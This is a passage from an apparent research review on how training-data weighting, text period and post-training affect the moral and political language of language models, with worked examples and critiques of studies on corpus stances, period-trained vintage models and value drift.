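
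The mismatch is harder to see with language models. If a model with a 2023 cutoff writes an advice column in 2026, the column is correctly dated, but its vocabulary comes from older text and whatever post-training added. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* found that most of the shifts in web text began well before 2022, so AI writing can't explain them all, though it may have sped them up in recent years.

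*It's High Time* (2025) describes methods for estimating the age of undated documents. Some compare a document's vocabulary with text from different periods, and others use outside clues, such as the first tweet that links to a page. The two kinds may give different dates for an AI-written page, because the outside clues would give the date of publication, while the vocabulary might point to the period of the model's training text.

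This matters for measuring change as well as for training. If many pages from 2026 repeat a model's usage from 2023, a count would suggest that the use of "trauma" had stopped changing, even if human writers had changed how they used it. If post-training had made the model use the word more often, the count could instead show a rise that didn't occur in human writing. Separating human usage from the model's would require a sample of recent text known to have been written without a model's help.

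## How much does the weighting of sources matter?

Two corpora with the same cutoff date can contain different moral language if one has more text from news and the other has more from books. A source's weight is its share of the training tokens after filtering and repetition. A modest change in one source's weight usually has little effect on how the corpus as a whole uses a moral word, but the effect is larger when one source supplies most of the word's uses. Choices about which web pages to keep can matter more than the balance between the web and other sources.

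### How sources get their weights

The table compares Ettinger and colleagues' training mix for the first stage of Olmo 3 with the larger pool of cleaned text they drew it from.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
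| Papers with mathematical notation | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

News, forums and advice columns are part of the web pages rather than listed separately, so their weights depend on how the developers cleaned and selected those pages.

Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed 84.6% of them, including spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and very short or repetitive pages. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate reduced the remaining 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. As a result, a widely copied news report lost most of its weight relative to a blog post that nobody had copied.

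Software then sorted the pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score. To train the scoring software, the researchers used conversations with chatbots, other instruction data and plain explanations from Reddit as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad ones. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful recent answer. Such a filter might favour pages that use harm words as chatbots and Reddit users do, which would unintentionally give recent usage more weight. Comparing the uses of "trauma" in high-scoring and low-scoring pages would test this.

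Ettinger and colleagues set the mixture ratios by training many small models on different mixtures of topics and sources, then using the results to predict which mixture would do best on tests that emphasised mathematics, code and general knowledge. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of pages about science, technology and software, and any change in the weight of political news or relationship advice was a side effect.

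Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to seven copies of the best web pages. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and include the top 5% seven times. The final mix included about 3.2 billion distinct web documents, just over 1% of the original number.

Later developers often build on these choices. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar filtering, deduplication, mixing and repetition of the training data for SKT's language model A.X K2. The model's English web text comes mainly from a collection that Nvidia had prepared, so Nvidia's filters can affect SKT's model.

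Publishers also influence how much weight each source gets. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. The crawler that collected Olmo 3's academic PDFs follows these instructions and does not bypass paywalls. If a newspaper starts to block crawlers in 2023, its older articles may remain in earlier crawls, so the corpus would contain its usage only up to 2023. Outlets that allow crawling would then supply more of the later news.

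Some developers change how they weight sources because of the values in the text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes special filtering of Russian-language data to reduce state propaganda. The developers cite a Latvian regulator's list of restricted media domains. They also filter by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the surviving web pages over-represent the official view.

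Outsiders can rarely examine how developers weight their sources. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, includes a criterion on whether they report the shares of domains such as news, social media and code.

### What doubling the news would do

Suppose "bullying" is common in news and rare in books, and news writers more often use it in a broad sense that would cover Arlene's case.

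| Invented data | Uses per million words | Uses in the broad sense | Weight in corpus A | Weight in corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 120 | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| Web | 40 | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Books | 20 | 10% | 15% | 15% |

The word's frequency in a corpus is the weighted average of its frequencies in the sources:

Corpus A: 0.05 × 120 + 0.80 × 40 + 0.15 × 20 = 41 per million

Corpus B: 0.10 × 120 + 0.75 × 40 + 0.15 × 20 = 45 per million

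To find the share of broad uses, multiply each source's contribution by its own broad share:

Corpus A: (6 × 0.6 + 32 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 41 ≈ 41%

Corpus B: (12 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 45 ≈ 43%

Doubling the weight of news makes the word about 10% more frequent in the corpus but hardly changes its mix of meanings. The web still supplies two-thirds of the uses, and the share of uses with the broad sense is similar in web text and news.

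Filtering the web pages could have a much larger effect. If the pages that survive filtering use the broad sense 60% of the time instead of 40%, the broad share in corpus A rises from 41% to 56%. Every weight in the table stays the same, so published mixture ratios would not show the change.

The balance of sources has more effect on a word's frequency when the word is concentrated in one source. Suppose a newer term also occurs 120 times per million words in news, but only twice in web text and once in books. Doubling the weight of news raises the term's overall frequency by 76%, from 7.75 to 13.65 per million. If each source has the same share of broad uses as before, the overall share rises only from 55% to 57%, because news already supplied most of the uses. A change in source weights can therefore make a term much more common without making its use noticeably broader.

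Weights can also change during training. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes small models that classify and compare texts. Their training has three stages, each with a different mix of English sources. The last column below applies the invented figures for "bullying" to the real weights, counting only these three sources.

| Stage | Educational web text | News | Books | Broad share of "bullying" (invented) |
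|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 41% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 29% |

The last stage has about a thirtieth as many tokens as the first, so it would barely alter an average over the whole corpus. But text near the end of training may influence the model out of proportion to its volume, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about AI. The books in the last stage are out of copyright, so they would bring in older usage.

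The reply to a particular prompt may differ from these averages. A prompt that reads like a news report should make the model draw on news usage, if its training text included enough news, just as old-fashioned wording should give older text more influence.

### Political stances in corpora and models

Ideally, researchers would test whether source weighting affects values by training matched models on the same sources in different proportions and comparing their moral judgements. The closest large study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), instead compares the political content of existing datasets with the answers of models trained on them. It covers six datasets used for three model families. The researchers randomly sampled the large datasets, excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, and had two language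 models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
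| SFT mix | Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral. The real ratios may be higher than those in the table, because the classifiers found only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a news test set but 75% of the right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then measured stances on eight policy issues: welfare, the environment, foreign policy, a liberal society, economic policy, public spending, migration, and law and order. For each issue, another language model decided whether a document supported a given policy, opposed it or did neither. With S supporting and O opposing documents:

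Corpus stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 622 ÷ 1,056, or 0.59. On law and order, 705 supported tougher policies and 919 opposed them, which gives a weak stance of −0.13.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version. The formula is:

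Model stance = (1 ÷ n) × Σ aⱼ × rⱼ

Here n is the number of statements about the policy that the model answered. The response rⱼ runs from −1 for consistent disagreement to 1 for consistent agreement, and aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it.

Across the eight issues, the stances of datasets and the models trained on them had an average correlation of 0.88. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.66 (not statistically significant) for Pythia and the Pile to 0.96 for the SFT mix and the version of Olmo 3 trained on it. A high correlation means that the model leans most strongly on the same issues as the documents, though not necessarily to the same degree.

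### What the correlation can support

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, so the uncertainty is large. The estimate for Falcon is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairs include Olmo 3, so the pairs are not independent tests.

The choice of issues probably makes the correlations look more informative than they are. Support counts as left-wing on four of the policies and right-wing on the other four. If a corpus had stances of 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest, and a model had stances of 0.1 and −0.1, their correlation would be exactly 1, even though they share only a leaning to the left. Much of the reported 0.88 could reflect this one leaning, repeated over eight issues.

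The corpora are also too similar to show which one influenced a model. The stances of the four pre-training datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and RefinedWeb and the Pile had a correlation of 0.997. Falcon's answers would therefore match the Pile about as well as they match RefinedWeb, its own training data. The slight difference between those two corpora also can't explain why Falcon's correlation is higher than Pythia's. Ceron and colleagues attribute Pythia's result to its many invalid answers.

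Another difficulty is that the classifiers are language models that learned from similar web text, so they may share some of the leanings the study set out to measure. Ceron and colleagues checked the stance classifier against 200 documents labelled by people, and it scored 0.81 out of 1. They also counted documents from news outlets classified as left- or right-leaning using human ratings of their articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%. This supports the direction of the imbalance, though the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

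Even with perfect classification, the pre-training text and the model's stance could share a common cause. If most people who write online favour environmental protection, that opinion will appear in pre-training text, in example answers and in the preferences of people who rate a model's replies. The model could have acquired it at any of these stages. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associative and do not show that altering the data would change a model's stance proportionally.

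The study's larger limitation for inherited normative drift is that it compares issues rather than periods, so it can't show whether a model's stance would have been different if the corpus had come from ten years earlier.

The similarity of the corpora is still useful evidence, because different teams built them with different filters and all four leaned the same way on every issue. The strength of the lean varied, most clearly on foreign and economic policy. Ordinary differences in curation therefore seem to affect how strongly a corpus leans more than its direction, which agrees with the small effect in the worked example. However, none of these developers was trying to change the politics of the text, and one who tried could probably shift it further.

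### Training on partisan text

In an earlier study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them further on six text collections of similar size. Three came from news and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. The researchers removed text that a classifier marked as hateful so that they could study the effect of ordinary partisan writing. They scored the models on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements with a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

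Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest reported change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or from moderately conservative to moderately liberal. Most of the other changes were small. On average, the Reddit collections moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while the news collections moved them by 0.64 and 0.61. The kind of source therefore mattered as well as its politics, and a token of forum text may have more influence than a token of news.

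Feng and colleagues also split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president. In most cases, the model trained on the later text was further from the centre. This is almost a test of drift, because it compares two periods within the same kind of source. But topics and writers also changed after 2017, so the difference could have arisen even if no word changed its meaning.

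Pre-training also affected what the models identified as hate speech. After fine-tuning on the same labelled examples, the version trained on left-leaning news correctly classified 89.9% of the test posts about Black people, compared with 88.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit. For posts about white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.9% and the left-leaning Reddit version 85.1%. These differences are small, but they show that the pre-training source can influence how a model applies a label such as "hate speech", even when the fine-tuning is identical.

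When Feng and colleagues gave RoBERTa more partisan text and more passes over it, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score did not approach either extreme. They acknowledge that critics have faulted the political compass for vague statements and unclear scoring. Training a finished model only on partisan text is also a much stronger intervention than raising the weight of news from 5% to 10%.

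"From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks" suggests that, among older models, BERT and its relatives may have been more socially conservative than the GPT models because books made up a larger share of their training text. The age of the books is unlikely to be the reason, since BookCorpus, the collection the paper mentions, consists mainly of novels that had recently been self-published online. The researchers also tested the two families differently, having BERT-type models fill in a missing word and GPT-type models write a response.

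In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) later studied widely used models. They found that the models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though they note that this comparison is correlational. In two further tests, commercial models answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

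### When one country or government supplies much of the text

A source that makes up little of a global corpus can still make up much of the text in one language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and found that they make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Suppose state media use a political term four times as often as other writers. With a weight of 17.8%, they would supply 46% of its uses, but with a weight of 1%, only 4%. At the higher weight, a government that changed its vocabulary could change much of what a model learns about the term in that language.

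English text has a similar imbalance among countries. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports 2021 tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, before developers had added much post-training. More than 93% of its training text was in English, and the researchers expected American values to dominate. They asked the model to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries and judged whether the summaries kept the values of the originals.

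One text was an Australian firearms law that makes gun ownership a privilege subject to public safety. Four of the six summaries kept this idea reasonably well. One warned that the government would eventually confiscate all firearms and end the right to self-defence, and told readers to contact their representatives. Another blamed the Greens party.

A passage by the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir criticises men who want a woman to resist before she submits. Six of nine outputs changed the passage's values, and one turned it into advice that women prefer dangerous men. The researchers also used a 2015 speech in which the German chancellor Angela Merkel presented the treatment of refugees as a constitutional duty. Ten of 20 outputs changed the speech's values, and one of these called for limits on immigration. The values in United Nations and UNESCO documents changed less, perhaps because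 many countries had already agreed on the wording.

These cases suggest that values common in the training text can replace those in the text a user supplies. They are weaker evidence that the replacement values were American. The gun summary addresses Australian citizens, and the Greens are an Australian party, so the model may have been imitating Australian opponents of gun control. The share of training text in English also doesn't show how much of it came from the United States. Johnson and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations, and OpenAI changed the model during the tests, so the counts do not estimate how often such shifts occurred.

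The effect of source weighting is also hard to isolate by comparing models from different countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found ideological differences between models from different regions that largely followed language. A model's region affects its training text, the languages it supports and the moderation rules its developer applies. A difference between a Chinese and an American model could therefore come from the weight of Chinese sources, from post-training or from both.

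## Do models trained on text from different periods judge differently?

Models trained on text from different periods answer some moral questions differently. It is much less clear that the period causes the difference, because the models researchers have compared also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of text they learned from, their size or their post-training. No published comparison isolates the effect of a moral word's meaning becoming broader.

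### Updating one model with newer text

Early work on this question used BERT-type models, which are small and learn to fill in missing words. *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested a series of models made by training RoBERTa further every three months on new English Twitter posts. Each version had therefore learned from the earlier posts as well as the newest ones.

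The tests were CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which both contrast a sentence that expresses a stereotype about a group with one that contradicts it. The score depends on which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. A score of 50 means no overall preference, and a higher score means the model leans towards the stereotypes. From March 2020 to September 2022, the overall scores hardly moved, averaging 45.9 on CrowS-Pairs and 57.2 on StereoSet, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.1 points. But religious bias on StereoSet rose from 51 to 63.

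The two tests give different results about which biases changed. On CrowS-Pairs, the religion score stayed below 50, so the models leaned slightly against religious stereotypes. Racial bias varied more than any other kind on CrowS-Pairs, which concentrates on skin colour, but less than any other kind on StereoSet. The rise from 51 to 63 may therefore depend on the particular sentences in StereoSet.

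The models' scores did not closely follow how negative the posts were either. Zhou and colleagues used software to rate whether posts mentioning a group were positive or negative. Posts containing typically Black or typically white American names became less negative from June 2020 to June 2021 and more negative from December 2021 to September 2022, but the models' racial bias followed a different pattern.

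The tone of the posts changed by more than sampling error. When the researchers drew five random samples from the same three months, the negativity of posts with women's names had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, compared with 2.03 points across the whole period. They did not run the equivalent check on the models because training is expensive, so chance differences between training rounds could explain some of the change in the models' scores.

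They also tested a series of RoBERTa models updated with text from 1810 to 2000 in the Corpus of Historical American English. Overall bias on CrowS-Pairs varied more from decade to decade than it had in the Twitter series, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, but the variation on StereoSet was about the same in both series. American crowdworkers wrote the CrowS-Pairs sentences recently, so the test may miss prejudices that were common in 1850 and have since disappeared.

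### Fine-tuning on novels from each decade

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, with 64 to 97 from each decade. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B separately on each decade's novels, producing 21 models. Each model completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times. GPT-4 sorted the completions by the gender, sexual orientation, race or religion of the person described.

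The table gives some of the results for Llama. Many completions fitted none of the categories.

| Novels from | CEO is a woman | Engaged woman has a same-sex partner | Person defacing a monument is Muslim | Mathematician is Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 22% | 28% |
| 1960s | 4% | 0% | 34% | 26% |
| 1970s | 8% | 0% | 18% | 28% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 36% | 22% |
| 1990s | 12% | 6% | 26% | 28% |
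| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 38% | 14% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 48% | 6% |

Madhusudan and colleagues highlight a rise in women in leadership roles from 8% to 22% (from 4 completions in 50 to 11). They also highlight a rise in negative portrayals of Islam from 26% to 38% (from 13 completions to 19) between the 1990s and the 2000s, which they attribute to attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one for Islam about one time in five, and the figure for the 1980s novels was already 36%. The rise in negative portrayals over the whole series, from 22% to 48%, is harder to attribute to chance.

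The researchers then checked whether the models had learned from the novels. They had the models continue phrases such as "A typical day in a major city during the 1950s looks like" and looked for names of people, places and organisations that also occur in the 1950s novels. For Llama, the overlap rose from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 23% afterwards. Gemini learned about equally well from novels in Books3, a collection that developers have used to train language models, and from novels outside it, so prior exposure to a book seems to have made little difference.

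They attribute the biases to the novels rather than the underlying models because the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. On average, 69% to 73% of completions about a nurse described a woman, and 47% to 53% of those about a CEO described a man.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most large collections of English text probably associate nurses with women and CEOs with men, so the models' results might have agreed without the novels. Their results agreed much less on the top student in a physics class, who was a woman in 47% of Gemini's completions, 34% of Llama's and 15% of Mixtral's. The CEO was a woman in 26% of Gemini's completions and 10% of Llama's, a larger gap than the one between Llama's 1950s and 2010s versions. A stronger check would be to shuffle the novels across decades, repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the trends disappear.

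Some answers can't have come from the novels alone. The role of CEO does not appear in the 1950s novels, so the 1950s model must have combined what they conveyed about men, women and work with what Llama had learned before. Madhusudan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a method based on word counts would give no result. But it also means that the 8% doesn't reflect the 1950s alone. The same model described a mathematician as Black in 28% of completions and white in 20%, yet bestsellers of the 1950s are very unlikely to have contained more Black mathematicians than white ones.

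The prompts also test expectations more than values. A model that more often makes the CEO a woman has learned that women run companies, but it might still give the same answer as before when asked whether they should.

### Whether fine-tuning can recreate a period

A model fine-tuned on old text has already learned from a great deal of recent text. Fine-tuning can make its prose look old without making its attitudes old, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and used software to estimate when each continuation was written. GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose, even when the prompt included 20 examples from the period. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini produced text whose estimated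 dates almost matched those of the real books.

Expert readers were harder to fool. For a second test, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which writers often explained as a fungal disease, and places outside Europe, about which they tended to make racial generalisations. The readers saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real text 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, whereas they would have chosen a perfect imitation as often as the real text. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pre-training on text from the period.

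Even experts found it hard to say which attitudes fit a period. In an earlier trial, three of them judged whether single answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They agreed 79% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. They had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric an answer needed to be. Anyone who grades a model's "1914 values" faces the same problem.

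Newer models imitate writing from the past much better than older ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. On questions that ask for a passage suited to a particular writer or publication, GPT-4o scored 26, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 54 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71 without fine-tuning. Real text averages 90 on this scale. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 made its prose much more authentic but lowered its score on filling gaps in a text from 66 to 39.

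The best models still exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from present norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. If a researcher asked a modern model to judge Arlene's pranks as a Victorian would, the answer could therefore overstate the moral difference between the two periods.

### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model avoids this problem because it has no recent text to imitate or suppress. Talkie, the largest that its developers know of, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web pages from FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. They publish both models on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page and offer the twin for controlled comparisons.

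In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues compared Talkie with its twin, which was trained on web pages. They gave each base model several possible answers to a question and recorded which one it assigned the highest probability. On questions about missing phrases and sentences, Talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, and the twin did so 18.2% of the time. On questions that call for a passage suited to a particular context, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. The training text clearly changes which historical language a model treats as probable. Style accounts for part of the gap, since a model trained on web pages gives modern wording a higher probability regardless of content.

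The same method could be used to study morals. Underwood and colleagues suggest testing advice from a 1910 conduct book by measuring the probability a model assigns to it when the prompt names different years, countries or genres. They think none of the models they tested is good enough for this yet.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Talkie disagreed with GPT-5.5, not with its own twin, in its moral verdicts on ten of twelve topics. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, euthanasia, interracial marriage, premarital sex and women in high political office. Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 verdicts from a model on each topic and generally treated the most common one as its position. Talkie was divided on euthanasia and on spanking.

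Four of the topics came from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions began in 1972. For each subject, the researchers chose the question on which public opinion had changed most, which made disagreement more likely. The other eight topics came from Gallup polls taken between 1936 and 1969. Talkie took the same side as the majority in the original poll on five of them. This is only a rough check, because Talkie's training text ends in 1930, before any of the polls were taken.

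Ranke-4B, built by a team of economic historians, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters and training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing its versions would at least hold model size constant. *A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Its developers tested its language skills and knowledge of events, but not its moral judgements.

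In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) looked for period prejudice in Polish models with up to 349 million parameters, trained on text from 1800 to 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a mid-sized model produced a hostile stock character of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. That prompt invites prejudice, so Kocur also used 2,577 neutral openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model mentioned such a group in 12.4% of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged three prejudiced.

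Three cases are too few for a useful estimate, and Kocur did not give the same prompts to a modern Polish model. Automated grading did not provide a useful estimate either. Five present-day language models graded 301 continuations by the same written criterion, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. Only a very large difference between periods would show up reliably with graders that disagree this much.

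### Other differences between the models

Talkie learned from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases, while its twin learned from web pages. Matching the two models' architecture and computation does not remove this difference. If the twin were more relaxed about sex before marriage, the cause could as easily be the informality of web writing as the passage of a century. TypewriterLM's training text is narrower than Talkie's, since almost 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's library.

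The mix of authors also changes over time. Men outnumber women among bestselling novelists, but the gap narrows in recent decades. That alone could raise the share of female CEOs in a model's answers, even if male and female novelists each kept writing as before. The text and the model would then have changed without any word taking on a broader meaning or any writer changing their mind.

Old text usually reaches a model through scans. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor text recognition explains part of Talkie's weaker performance on general tests. Kocur tried to correct a sample of scanned Polish passages by hand, but 45% were too badly damaged. A model that has learned from garbled text may answer moral questions more randomly, and random answers to a question with two possible verdicts look like a moderate opinion.

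Later text can also get into an old corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* traces its model's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a library catalogue that dates journals by the year they began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Few later facts seem to get in, since no vintage model in the same study's test could describe more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But later social values are harder to detect, and the developers acknowledge that their test may miss them. Any that got in would probably make an old model look more modern and so hide part of a real difference between periods.

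Talkie's developers began post-training the chat version on question-and-answer pairs from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, which may have made it more proper than ordinary writing of the time. After the grading by Claude, they also trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from their announcement quoted by the software developer Willison. These conversations could have made its moral judgements still more modern.

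It is unclear whether this affected the ten disagreements with GPT-5.5. Yakura and colleagues write in one appendix that their historical model has no instruction tuning, and in another that the participants' version was instruction-tuned. If the verdicts came from the base model, Claude had no influence on them.

TypewriterLM's developers tried to keep all modern language out of post-training. Each answer in its training examples could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The model could learn from these examples to call an office prank "harassment" only if an old passage used the word. But Claude Opus wrote many of the instructions paired with the answers.

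The wording of a test can also favour one period. *A Language Model from 1913* took everyday reasoning questions that required no recent knowledge and rewrote them in the style of the 1800s. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. The gap between the two more than halved, though the rewritten questions were meant to be as difficult as the originals. Moral questions in present-day English probably put a vintage model at a similar disadvantage.

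A vintage model may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Kocur's largest model, when asked when the Berlin Wall fell, described a building that collapsed in 1896 and killed a crown prince. Talkie treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a prompt about childbirth, so Yakura and colleagues changed the wording to "deliberately end a pregnancy". The same problem can arise with words whose meanings have widened. If a researcher asks Talkie whether Arlene has suffered "trauma", it may treat the question as one about physical injury. A "no" would then not show how it judges the pranks.

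### What a clean test would hold fixed

For a clean test, researchers would train pairs of models from scratch, one on text from, say, 1975 to 1985 and the other on text from 2005 to 2015. Both models would have the same architecture and train on the same number of tokens, with the same shares of news, fiction and research, preferably from the same publications. The researchers would train each model several times from different random starting points, because a difference between periods means little unless it exceeds the difference between repeated runs. They would test the base models, or give all of them identical post-training. The questions would describe acts like the pranks on Arlene in wording natural to both periods, with and without a moral label. People would grade the answers without knowing which model produced them.

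This would show whether the period matters, but not whether vocabulary or opinion is responsible. A third model could help separate the two. Researchers would train it on the newer text after replacing "bullying" with a plain description of the act wherever a writer applies the word to a case outside its older meaning. If this model judged the pranks as mildly as the older model does, the label would be responsible for the difference. If it judged them as harshly as the newer model does, the cause would lie in the rest of the text.

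Small versions of this experiment would be affordable. Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104, and Underwood and colleagues put the cost of a model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 at $1,440. But models this small write with little coherence, so their moral answers might be too erratic to compare.

The existing comparisons with Talkie can't replace such a test, because they span almost a century. Laws, religious practice, medicine and women's employment all changed in that time, and attitudes changed with them. Of the twelve topics, perhaps only spanking involves a harm word, "abuse", whose meaning has since widened. Dividing the difference by ten also wouldn't give the effect of one decade, because harm words declined slightly in books before rising from about 1980. Two models with cutoffs in 1930 and 1960 might even differ in the opposite direction from two with cutoffs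 in 1980 and 2010.

Some model families have closely spaced cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions small models trained on historical newspapers, with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. Kocur describes ChronoGPT, a series with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, whose developers wanted to keep later information out of financial forecasts. Researchers could ask ChronoGPT moral questions to study the 2010s surge in words for prejudice. Neither family has cutoffs in the 1980s or early 1990s, when several harm words changed most in meaning.

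## What does post-training do to inherited norms?

Most people use assistants rather than base models. Developers post-train assistants with current staff, fairly recent models and newly written rules. A base model may have learned to use "bullying" as writers did in 2015, but post-training can change how the assistant applies the word and the advice it gives.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Next comes preference optimisation, in which the developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, marks one in each pair as better, and trains the model to produce answers more like the better ones. Whoever writes the examples or picks the better answers brings in moral norms, which can date from a different period than the norms in the pretraining text.

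### Raters, graders and written principles

Suppose Arlene asks an assistant in training what to do about the pranks. One answer calls them bullying and recommends a formal complaint, while the other suggests a quiet word with her colleagues. A human rater with a broad concept of bullying will probably prefer the first. Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters would prefer. The reward model then scores answers that no rater has seen, so the concept of bullying that raters held when they did the work can spread well beyond the cases they judged.

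Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Drifts* that models often write and score the answers in widely used preference datasets. A model that grades answers in 2026 may have learned how to use moral terms from text written years earlier, so the date of the grading doesn't show which period's norms it applies. If many developers rely on the same few graders, their assistants may end up with similar norms.

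Written principles are easier to date. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. The assistant therefore probably learns a principle partly through another model's interpretation of it.

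In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect that parts of their thinking may look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and they plan to revise the document. They credit several Claude models as co-authors, so the principles are not purely the work of people. On political and social topics, they want Claude to use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones where possible. If training achieves this, Claude will use some contested words less often than they appear in its pre-training text, but it won't necessarily judge the acts they describe any differently.

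### Which stage changes a model's stances most

Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through post-training: two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. At intervals during training they sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. When two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand, the agreement was 92%. For each stance, they calculated:

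Drift magnitude = average probability after a training stage − average probability before it

They call such changes value drifts, meaning movement during training rather than differences between historical periods.

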